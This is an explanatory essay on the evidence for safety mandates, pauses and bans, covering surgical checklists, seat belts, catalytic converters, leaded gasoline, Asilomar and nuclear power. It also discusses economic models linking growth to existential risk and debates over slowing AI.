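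The evidence for the standards is thin. John Eichhorn, who led the work on them, counted ten serious accidents among the 757,000 healthy patients treated at the Harvard hospitals before the standards and one among the 244,000 treated afterward. If nothing had changed, a split at least that favorable would have turned up by chance about one time in five. Cheney and colleagues (2006) examined claims from 1975 to 2000 and found that the share involving death or brain damage fell steadily, with no visible connection to the spread of oximeters. In Denmark, Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have an oximeter or not. Anesthetists with oximeters detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but deaths and complications were about as common in both groups. The trial could hardly have shown a difference in deaths, though, because at the rate of the 1970s and 1980s, anesthesia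 alone would have killed about one of its patients.

Oximeters and standards probably prevented some anesthesia deaths, though such deaths were already declining. No hospital is likely to run a trial big enough to settle this, and few anesthetists would now agree to work without an oximeter.

### The checklist

Gawande and a team working with the World Health Organization (WHO) tested a much cheaper measure, a 19-item surgical checklist (Haynes et al. 2009). The operating team stopped to go through it before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. For example, they confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checked that they had given antibiotics on time, and counted the sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5 percent among the 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals adopted the checklist to 0.8 percent among the 3,955 treated afterward, and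 major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

Ontario's government made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, comparing over 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with over 100,000 in the three months after. The death rate within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

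The two studies disagree partly because they took place in different settings. In the four richer cities of the 2009 trial, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance, and most of the clear gain in survival came from the four poorer ones. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has less to gain from a reminder. The 2009 trial also had no comparison group, so any other improvement in those hospitals, including any that came from staff being watched, would have counted in the checklist's favor. The Ontario result's uncertainty range runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, so it is compatible with a useful effect but not with a halving of deaths.

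The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape offered another explanation, that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone stopping to talk. Some evidence supports him. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a program in American veterans' hospitals that used checklists and methods from aviation to train surgical teams to brief one another and speak up. Deaths fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7 percent in 34 that had not yet done so.

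Unlike a machine guard, a surgical checklist protects people only if the team using it pays attention. A government can require hospitals to have a checklist and can count the completed forms, but it can't easily require a junior nurse to interrupt a surgeon or the surgeon to listen. For the same reason, a trial in eight hospitals that volunteered probably overstates what a mandate will achieve across a province.

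### A test that is also a delay

Antisepsis, better equipment and training, all engineering in the broad sense, did the most to make surgery and anesthesia safer. Malpractice costs pushed anesthetists to work on safety, and their own profession wrote most of the rules. Incentives did much less to make drugs safer. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility for the elixir deaths, and no court convicted thalidomide's maker. A patient who can't tell that a drug has harmed her is unlikely to sue. Drug makers also had less reason than toaster makers to pay for honest tests, since buyers couldn't see the results for themselves.

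The drug laws therefore mattered more than any law did in surgery. They made careless companies do what careful ones might have done anyway, and they gave toxicologists a place to apply their methods. But requiring companies to pass a test before selling a drug is also a form of restraint, because nobody can buy the drug in the meantime. Kelsey's refusal and Peltzman's missing drugs both resulted from that wait. Proposals to license AI models before release would impose the same kind of restraint.

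How long patients wait for a drug depends on what it is being tested for. A few weeks of tests on rats would have kept Elixir Sulfanilamide off the market, so requiring such safety tests delays drugs very little. Showing that a drug works takes years and hundreds or thousands of patients, and the requirement to do so causes most of the harm that Peltzman and Tabarrok complain about. It also produced evidence that companies had seldom gathered before. Critics who would abolish it have to explain who else would pay for a trial like the one that exposed the danger of the heart drugs, since the manufacturer would most likely lose a product.

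## When did a mandate, a ban or a pause make people safer?

Drug companies spend years gathering evidence that a new medicine works, but seat belts were already in use when states began to require them. Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some of their 1956 cars, and some drivers had already installed their own. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars, reports that Wisconsin required front belts in new cars from 1961 and that about half the states had such laws by 1964. Carmakers made front lap belts standard by about 1965, and a federal rule required them from 1968.

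In 1980 only 11 percent of drivers wore seat belts, according to figures cited in a Marist Poll history of the subject. A 1985 study for the carmakers found that 86 percent of Americans believed belts saved lives, but the CDC put use early that year at 15 percent.

Engineers had tried to close this gap. Buzzers and warning lights raised belt use to about 28 percent in some 1973 models, according to the National Academies. For the 1974 models NHTSA required an interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement within about a year.

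In July 1984 the federal government ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or belts that fastened themselves. It promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Carmakers, who didn't want to install air bags, lobbied for the state laws, and New York's took effect that December. Belt use there rose from 16 percent to 57 percent within three months, then fell to 46 percent six months later, according to the CDC. Nationally, 49 percent of drivers wore belts by 1990. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports 91.3 percent use among people in front seats.

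Kahane estimated how many people belts and other equipment saved by working backward from real crashes. Of 1,000 drivers killed in frontal collisions in 1960 cars without belts or air bags, a steering column that gives way on impact would have saved 121. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have saved 42 percent of the remaining 879, leaving 510, and air bags another 129. So for every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in fully equipped cars, Kahane infers that the equipment saved 619 others. Applying this method to all the deaths on record, he estimated that the equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 through 2012. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) attributes 329,715 of these, more than half, to seat belts.

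The timing suggests that the state laws caused much of this. Kahane's index of the risk of dying in an average vehicle usually fell slowly, as new cars replaced old ones. Its only abrupt drop came between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

The equipment was fairly cheap. NHTSA's *Mineta Announces Study* (2005) says federal standards had added about $839 and 125 pounds to the average car. At 15 million new vehicles a year, the $839 comes to about $13 billion, or a little under half a million dollars for each life saved in 2012. The actual cost was somewhat higher, because the $839 excludes later equipment.

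### Did drivers give back the gain?

Kahane's method largely takes the number of crashes as given, so it would miss any deaths that belts caused by making drivers careless. Sam Peltzman, the economist who estimated how many drugs the 1962 law prevented, argued in 1975 that drivers did become more careless. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down, and the extra danger also falls on pedestrians, whom belts don't protect.

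In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong describe how Peltzman reached this result. He asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the 1966 safety regulations, and the assistant could find no benefit from them. Peltzman concluded that the rules had caused more accidents but less harmful ones, so about as many drivers died as before.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found that belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths. Part of the disagreement may come from timing. By Kahane's index, all the new equipment together had cut risk by less than a tenth as late as 1975, because many people still drove older cars and few wore belts, so Peltzman was looking for a small effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile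 safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers' behaviour offset some of the gain, but the direct effect of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" this.

States passed seat belt laws in different years, which made a better test possible. Pedestrians are a useful check because seat belts can't protect them. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die as more drivers buckle up. But people are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would make belts look harmful even if they had no effect on driving. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, avoided this problem by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

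Cohen and Einav found that a law requiring seat belts raised their use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a car just because the driver wasn't wearing one, and by about 11 points if police needed another reason to stop it. Each extra point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Belts were worth requiring, but officials had probably overstated the benefit.

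Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with data through 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers cut deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws had a smaller effect, and in some calculations no measurable one. They mostly found no increase in pedestrian deaths, but when they gave populous states more weight, three of four comparisons showed an increase after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger one. Added pedestrian deaths may therefore offset a little of the gain, but far from all of it.

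Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He says he never told anyone not to wear a seat belt. He stands by the theory that people respond to a safety rule by changing their behavior, and says his critics dispute only how much behavior changes.

### A useless lock and a better windshield

A mandate can also fail because it requires the wrong thing. From 1968, federal rules required two-door cars to have locks meant to keep the folding front seats from tipping forward in a crash. A lock had to withstand 20 times the weight of the seat back, but the rule didn't account for a passenger sitting behind it. In NHTSA's crash tests at 26.5 miles per hour, the dummy in the back seat broke the lock or tore the whole front seat loose every time. Kahane reports that crash records showed no measurable benefit from the locks.

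Windshields became safer without a federal rule. Older windshields had a thin layer of plastic between two sheets of glass, and in a crash the broken glass tore through the plastic and cut people's faces. Glassmakers and carmakers doubled the thickness of the plastic and loosened its bond with the glass, so that the windshield bulged instead of tearing. All American cars had the new type by the 1966 model year, two years before the federal standard took effect. Serious facial cuts from windshields fell by 74 percent, one of the largest reductions NHTSA has measured for a safety feature. The new windshields had little effect on deaths.

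A buyer might pay for a windshield that protects his own face, and carmakers needed no law to supply it. Seat belts were harder to sell because drivers had to fasten them on every trip. Cleaner exhaust was harder still, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

### A target before there was a device

Sixteen years after Eugene Houdry demonstrated his catalyst, no carmaker was selling one as standard equipment. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required new cars to emit about 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. When Congress set these targets, nobody had a device that could meet them and last for years in an ordinary car.

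Crawford writes that the leaking vapors engineers caught first made up only about 40 percent of the hydrocarbons. The rest, along with all the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, came out of the tailpipe. Engineers hoped to use cheap metals such as copper, iron or nickel as catalysts, but these failed the tests. Some candidate materials wore out quickly, and others evaporated or formed carcinogens that could have flaked off into the air. Only rare metals passed every test, and by Crawford's calculation miners had to dig about a ton of rock for each car.

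Engineers tried to spread the metals thinly by coating a bed of ceramic pellets with them. In one early test the engine sucked the pellets back in and was ruined, and in another design the pellets blocked the exhaust. Carmakers fixed these faults and sold cars with pellet converters, but later switched to a single ceramic block with a honeycomb of narrow channels, which was smaller and let the exhaust through more easily.

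Nitrogen oxides took longer because they need the opposite chemistry. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide break down by taking up oxygen, which works best when the engine gets plenty of air, while nitrogen oxides break down by giving up oxygen, which works best when the engine gets extra fuel. A single converter could do both only if the air-fuel mixture stayed within a narrow range. The oxygen sensor and computer in the 1981 converters kept it there. Crawford calls this the first use of computer control in cars.

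Carmakers told the government they couldn't meet the deadline. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them an extra year and a looser interim limit, and the converters in most 1975 cars met that limit. Congress allowed further delays. The original limit on hydrocarbons took effect with the 1980 models, and the final limit on nitrogen oxides was weaker than Congress had first planned. The law had required more than engineers could do at first, but the cuts of 76 and 96 percent that Crawford reports had still arrived by the early 1980s. Ozone, a main ingredient of smog, peaked in Los Angeles in the late 1960s and has declined since, although the city now has more people and cars.

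The Clean Air Act limited pollution and let carmakers choose the method, whereas the seat-lock rule set a test for a part. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter by designing an engine that burned its fuel more completely. The law would have worked about as well if Houdry's converter had failed, provided that somebody had a better idea.

### Taking the lead out of gasoline

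The converters also helped remove lead from gasoline, because lead coats the catalyst and stops it from working. Oil companies had added a lead compound since 1923 to keep engines from knocking. In 1924 the compound poisoned workers who were making it, and five of them died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers stopped selling leaded gasoline in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that slower harm might appear with wider use and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926. The government didn't follow up, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

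That pause lasted about a year and protected almost nobody, because a study of a few months couldn't detect harm that builds up over many years. From 1974 the EPA required larger gas stations to sell unleaded fuel for cars with catalytic converters. It also limited the lead in other gasoline, and in 1986 lowered the limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon. Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996, when few Americans were still buying it.

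Between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent. The reduction of lead in gasoline doesn't account for all of the fall, because food companies had also stopped sealing cans with lead solder.

Refiners could replace lead by processing the oil further or by adding other compounds, and the ban cost drivers little because either method added only a few cents a gallon. One of those compounds, MTBE, later polluted groundwater, an example of a solution creating a new problem. The low cost doesn't explain the delay, since chemists in the 1920s already knew that alcohol also prevented engine knock.

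Removing lead from gasoline can be classed as restraint or as a mandate. The rules capped and then banned the additive for the companies that made it, while drivers just had to use a different pump. Many of the bans people remember as successes also stopped one ingredient and let the activity continue.

### Eight months without some experiments

In the early days of genetic engineering, researchers paused some of their own work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and experiments that might put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

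The pause ended because the conference agreed on precautions that would make most of the work acceptable. Participants sorted experiments by risk and matched precautions to each level. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded, and praised the "exemplary responsibility of the scientific community".

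Crawford, who accepts narrow or temporary bans, holds up Asilomar as a model, and people who want to slow AI down cite it too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists it as a case of people holding back a valuable technology. The two uses are compatible because the scientists paused their work and later resumed it, but Grace's emphasizes the pause and Crawford's the resumption.

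It is uncertain whether the pause made anyone safer. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA, and officials relaxed most of the rules from 1979 onward. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Others think it was worth waiting eight months to find out whether the danger was real. The absence of accidents fits both views, because the precautions may have worked or there may have been little to guard against.

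Critics also object that scientists judged their own research with little public input. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months to hold its own review.

It is also unclear how far the example carries over to other fields. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do these experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell, whereas the Ethyl Corporation was selling the lead additive. Asilomar also didn't deal with deliberate misuse, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons program in those years.

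### The reactors nobody built

Writers in the progress movement use nuclear power as their main example of the harm done by restraining a technology. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to new technologies, estimates that some countries lose tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by restraining nuclear power. It also says that safety oversight raised the cost of building an American reactor tenfold.

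Early reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them, as wind and solar power later did. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition ended this trend around 1970. Companies then built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments with new designs, so they learned more slowly how to build reactors cheaply and safely. If this is right, restraining a technology can also slow the work of making it safer.

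When reactors close, the deaths come from whatever replaces them. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that in Europe each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal caused about 25 deaths, mainly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor makes about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would cause about 200 more deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 20. Kharecha and Hansen used similar figures in 2013 to calculate that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

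Germany closed several reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and more in later years. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that power from coal and imports mostly replaced them, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The death estimate comes from models of how pollution affects health, because doctors can't attribute a particular death to a particular power plant. But coal is so much deadlier than nuclear power that the models could be wrong by a factor of ten without reversing the result.

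Nuclear accidents don't close the gap with coal either. About 30 people died soon after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, and a United Nations forum estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer. Some other estimates are several times higher. At the European death rate for coal power, coal plants generating as much electricity as twenty reactors would kill 4,000 people every year.

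The claim that safety rules stopped reactor construction is the weaker part of the case. Growth in American electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates raised the cost of any project that took ten years to finish. Utilities canceled coal plants too. They had canceled many reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and some projects suffered from poor management and from designs that kept changing during construction. France avoided much of this by building standard designs for a single national utility, and its costs rose much less. Some of the canceled American reactors would have produced power that nobody needed, so canceling them caused no deaths.

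Nobody can observe the accident record that weaker rules would have produced, either. AI Impacts calls public support for the present safety regime "gravely mistaken", which fits the mortality figures if reactors would have stayed nearly as safe under lighter rules. Some of the rules surely made reactors safer, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. AI Impacts also doubts that its cases prove as much as they seem to. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility can't sell, so utilities may have had less reason to build reactors than the total benefit suggests.

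Holding back nuclear power probably caused deaths wherever utilities burned coal instead. A pause is no safer than what people do in the meantime. Biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 turned to other experiments, while utilities went on burning coal.

### How often has restraint held?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which societies delayed or gave up a technology, though many still need checking. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the dangerous weapons governments built and forget the ones they only planned. Of some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter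 radioactive dust.

But governments and companies give up technologies for many reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas also lists electric cars, which lost their early share of the American market partly because buyers thought gasoline cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time also limited their range. If a technology disappears because it works poorly, that is weak evidence that people can resist one that works well. A list of cases where somebody stopped also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts to stop.

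AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts has studied three such cases in detail, and in all three restraint lasted for years:

- **Nuclear power.** Many countries blocked or slowed it, and Italy banned it.
- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have discouraged even small experiments.
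- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Successfully restraining a technology doesn't necessarily make people safer. The delay in challenge trials probably caused many deaths, as did the stall in nuclear power. Nobody knows whether geoengineering would do more good than harm. In a similar case from Grace's list, the FDA barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s into the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Grace argues that people have often slowed valuable technologies, sometimes out of excessive caution, so slowing another one would be nothing new. She doesn't claim that these decisions were wise.

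Several things helped restraint last. Regulators could see anyone building a reactor, and both reactor and drug regulators risked more blame for approving something than for refusing it. A drug company that ran an unapproved challenge trial would have lost its standing among doctors. In geoengineering, by contrast, restraint rested on a taboo among a small group of scientists. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

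Some actors may also ignore a ban or pause. AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what others condemned. Partial compliance still helps when the harm grows with the amount of the activity, as with lead in gasoline, but it helps much less when a single violator could do most of the damage, as AI Impacts fears is the case with powerful AI.

| Case | What came first | What did the work |
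|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Belts, on sale from 1956 | State laws that made people wear them |
| Catalytic converter | A working catalyst in 1954, then a legal target in 1970 before a durable device existed | The target, and the engineering it paid for |
| Leaded gasoline | Known substitutes, then a pause in 1925–26 that changed little | Limits on lead, helped by cheap substitutes and by converters that needed unleaded fuel |
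| Asilomar | A voluntary pause of about eight months | Agreed precautions, though the size of the danger is unknown |
| Nuclear power | Working reactors, then tighter rules, weaker demand and costly loans | Restraint probably cost lives where coal replaced reactors |

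## Does safety technology arrive on its own, and in time?

Engineers cleaned up car exhaust after chemists traced smog to it. It is harder to see how a society can protect itself from dangers nobody has identified yet. Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist whose work Thierer recommended to Crawford, thought the best protection was to get richer. He argued this in an essay, *Richer is Safer* (1980), and a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988).

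Between 1870 and 1970, Wildavsky wrote, almost every increase in wealth came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. A 1981 reprint of his essay cites British data showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. He thought governments were wrong to spend so heavily on preventing one suspected danger after another. Usually they would do better to build up money, knowledge and skills and use them on whatever went wrong, an approach he called resilience.

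Suppose a town has $10 million and faces ten equally likely disasters, one of which will happen. Preventing any one of them costs $3 million, and repairing the damage costs $6 million. If the town prevents three, there is a 70 percent chance that one of the other seven will happen, and the town will have only $1 million left for repairs. If it saves its money, it can repair the damage from whichever one happens. But if one of the ten would kill everybody in town, the town should prevent that one, and it will still have enough to repair the damage from any of the others. Wildavsky agreed that societies should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though he thought that learning from errors usually works better.

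Crawford extends the argument from wealth to broad progress, since science and industry built for other purposes also help against threats nobody planned for. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades, partly in the hope of treating cancer, and their work let companies produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year.

Wealth and safety have been linked historically, but that doesn't show that wealth is enough to make people safer. Some of the British pattern exists because sick people earn less. People also need a reason to spend money on safety. American factory owners could afford metal guards long before they fitted them, and injury rates rose during economic booms.

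A deeper objection is that some dangers grow with the same capabilities that protect people. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen develops it in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He argues that as people understand the world better, small groups can do more damage. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that would let a few people cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but biologists have already made mousepox far deadlier by accident, and Nielsen thinks that discoveries under present institutions will probably produce such a recipe one day.

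Wildavsky's statistics can't settle whether safety technology arrives on its own and in time, because death rates don't reflect the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Life expectancy rose in the 1950s and 1960s while the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Risk that rises and then falls

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the economist Philip Trammell have turned "richer is safer" into a mathematical model of existential risk. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner summarized the conclusion of an early version as "it is growth that leads to safety". Later versions are more careful, and one dated December 2025 narrows the conclusion. The equation and numbers below come from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024).

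They first point out that halting technological progress is dangerous if existing technology already poses a risk. If technology such as nuclear weapons carries a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe each year, and that never changes, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. It can survive in the long run only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero. If further technology will bring that about, developing it sooner means fewer years at risk.

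The full model explains why the risk might fall. The chance of catastrophe per year, which they call the hazard rate, is

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

- $\delta_t$ is the hazard rate in year $t$.
- $A_t$ is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
- $x_t$ is the share of that maximum they do consume, from 0 to 1. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by not using dangerous methods.
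- $\alpha$ is how strongly the hazard rises with technology, and $\beta$ is how strongly it falls when people consume a smaller share.
- $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.

In the main example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they instead consume only as much as before, $x$ falls to ½ and the hazard halves, since 2 × (½)² = ½. If they consume 41 percent more than before, the hazard stays the same.

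How much consumption people will give up for safety depends on how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. They use a standard estimate, under which giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts half as much once consumption has quadrupled. Richer people also have a better future to lose. So a poor society consumes everything, and its hazard rises along with its technology. Eventually the sacrifice hurts little enough, and the hazard is high enough, that people start giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls as incomes grow a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one.

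The example begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024, a figure taken from the economist Nicholas Stern and not a measurement. The hazard peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of the 2 percent that technology would allow. People in the example eventually give up most of their potential growth for safety, yet their chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, counting from 2024, is only 65 percent.

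If technology jumps ten years ahead overnight, the hazard immediately rises by 22 percent, because more dangerous technology has arrived. But humanity skips the risk it would have run during those ten years. The hazard over those years adds up to 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011, and removing it raises the chance of survival from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent.

That is a small gain for a decade of progress. Cutting the hazard by a tenth in every future year would raise the chance of survival to about 68 percent.

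The gain also depends on safety efforts jumping ahead together with the technology. If people instead give up the same share of consumption for safety in each calendar year as they would have without the jump, the hazard is 22 percent higher in every future year, and the chance of survival falls from 65 percent to 59 percent. That loss is about eight times as large as the gain. The assumption that society always runs ten years late on safety is harsh, but the comparison shows how much survival depends on safety efforts keeping up with technology.

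Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of the same problem, in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology. Humanity has some chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough, but none if it grows faster than a certain rate.

### What the result depends on

The model's conclusion depends on $\beta$ being larger than $\alpha$. Otherwise, people could not lower the hazard even by giving up all the gains from new technology. It also depends on the value of extra consumption falling quickly enough as people get richer. If it falls too slowly, people never give up enough for safety, and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic estimates that support the second assumption, but those estimates come from how people work, save and invest, not from how they treat the risk of extinction.

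The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the 2020 version in *High risk, low reward* for tying existential risk to how much people consume, when the worst risks more plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made risk depend on the level of technology, and they think the revised model withstands his criticism.

A harder problem is that the hazard may depend on how fast technology advances as well as how far it has advanced. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, but the danger of testing something for the first time comes from the test itself. If humanity runs ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance of disaster is 9.6 percent whether they take ten years or fifty. Stopping before the first experiment would avoid the whole risk.

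Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this possibility by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power. If people do nothing extra for safety, going faster lowers the total risk when that power is below 1 and makes no difference when it is exactly 1, as with the ten experiments. Going faster raises the risk when the power is above 1, which might happen if researchers running several dangerous projects at once had less time to learn from each.

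When people respond by spending more on safety, speed helps in a wider range of cases. That result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way, since it costs no more when twice as many laboratories are at work, but safety cabinets don't because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates this benefit.

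The 2024 paper concluded that people concerned about survival should "often cheer technological advances despite their short-term hazards". The 2025 abstract says instead that there is a rate of growth that minimizes risk, which is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth reduces risk up to that rate, after which people have to choose between more growth and less risk. A passage from the newer paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says the best rate can be finite when risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. 2PM, a business newsletter, took the simpler lesson that risk "is outrun". This is true only below the best rate, and nobody knows what that rate is.

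*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, please!, combines Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with Wildavsky's argument and ends by warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. The model supports this less than it seems to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". Aschenbrenner has also warned that racing to build superintelligent AI would create extreme risks. The newsletter adds that the economist Chad Jones reached a more cautious result with a different model, in which even unlimited wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, though people might accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives.

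The model also assumes that somebody makes sensible decisions about safety for the whole world. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than even an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But if the effort is still well below what it should be, growth may bring more danger without enough extra safety.

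In the model, a rich society can always choose to spend more on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how people could lose that choice by handing control to an AI system whose values are fixed before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk.

### Which kinds of safety people will pay for

Nielsen asks which kinds of safety a society supplies well and which badly. He thinks markets do well when a product hurts its buyer quickly and visibly. His example is the de Havilland Comet, whose sales never recovered from its crashes. Airlines and passengers had a strong reason to avoid the Comet, but making later jets safer also required the British government to ground it and find the cause of the crashes.

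Refrigerators are a better test because they posed one danger to their owners and another to everyone. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were much safer for owners. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light. No buyer could protect the ozone layer by choosing a different refrigerator, so governments negotiated the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol to replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. It expected to sell them and supported the switch. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have succeeded if DuPont had fought them.

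He argues that markets supply too little safety when the harm is slow, hard to measure, or spread thinly over many people. His examples include asbestos and leaded gasoline. He also says that car companies opposed seat belt laws, although by the 1980s the companies were lobbying for them.

Economists explain part of this with the idea of a public good, something people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Suppose that checking a city's sewage for new viruses costs $2 million a year and is worth $5 a year to each of its million residents. The service is worth $5 million a year in total, so the city should buy it. But residents get the same protection whether or not they pay, so each is better off letting the others pay, and a company selling the service by subscription might go broke. Cities solve this problem by funding such services with taxes.

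Protection against existential risk is a public good for the whole world, but there is no world government to tax people for it, and most of those who would benefit haven't been born. Even in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this can greatly delay sacrifices for safety. Suppose twenty equal countries each decide alone how much to give up. When one of them gives up 1 percent of its consumption, the hazard falls by only a twentieth as much as it would if they all did. A rough calculation with the same constants as before suggests that each would wait about a century longer before giving up anything than if they decided together. By then the hazard would be about 1.5 percent a year, and humanity would have had only about an even chance of surviving until that point.

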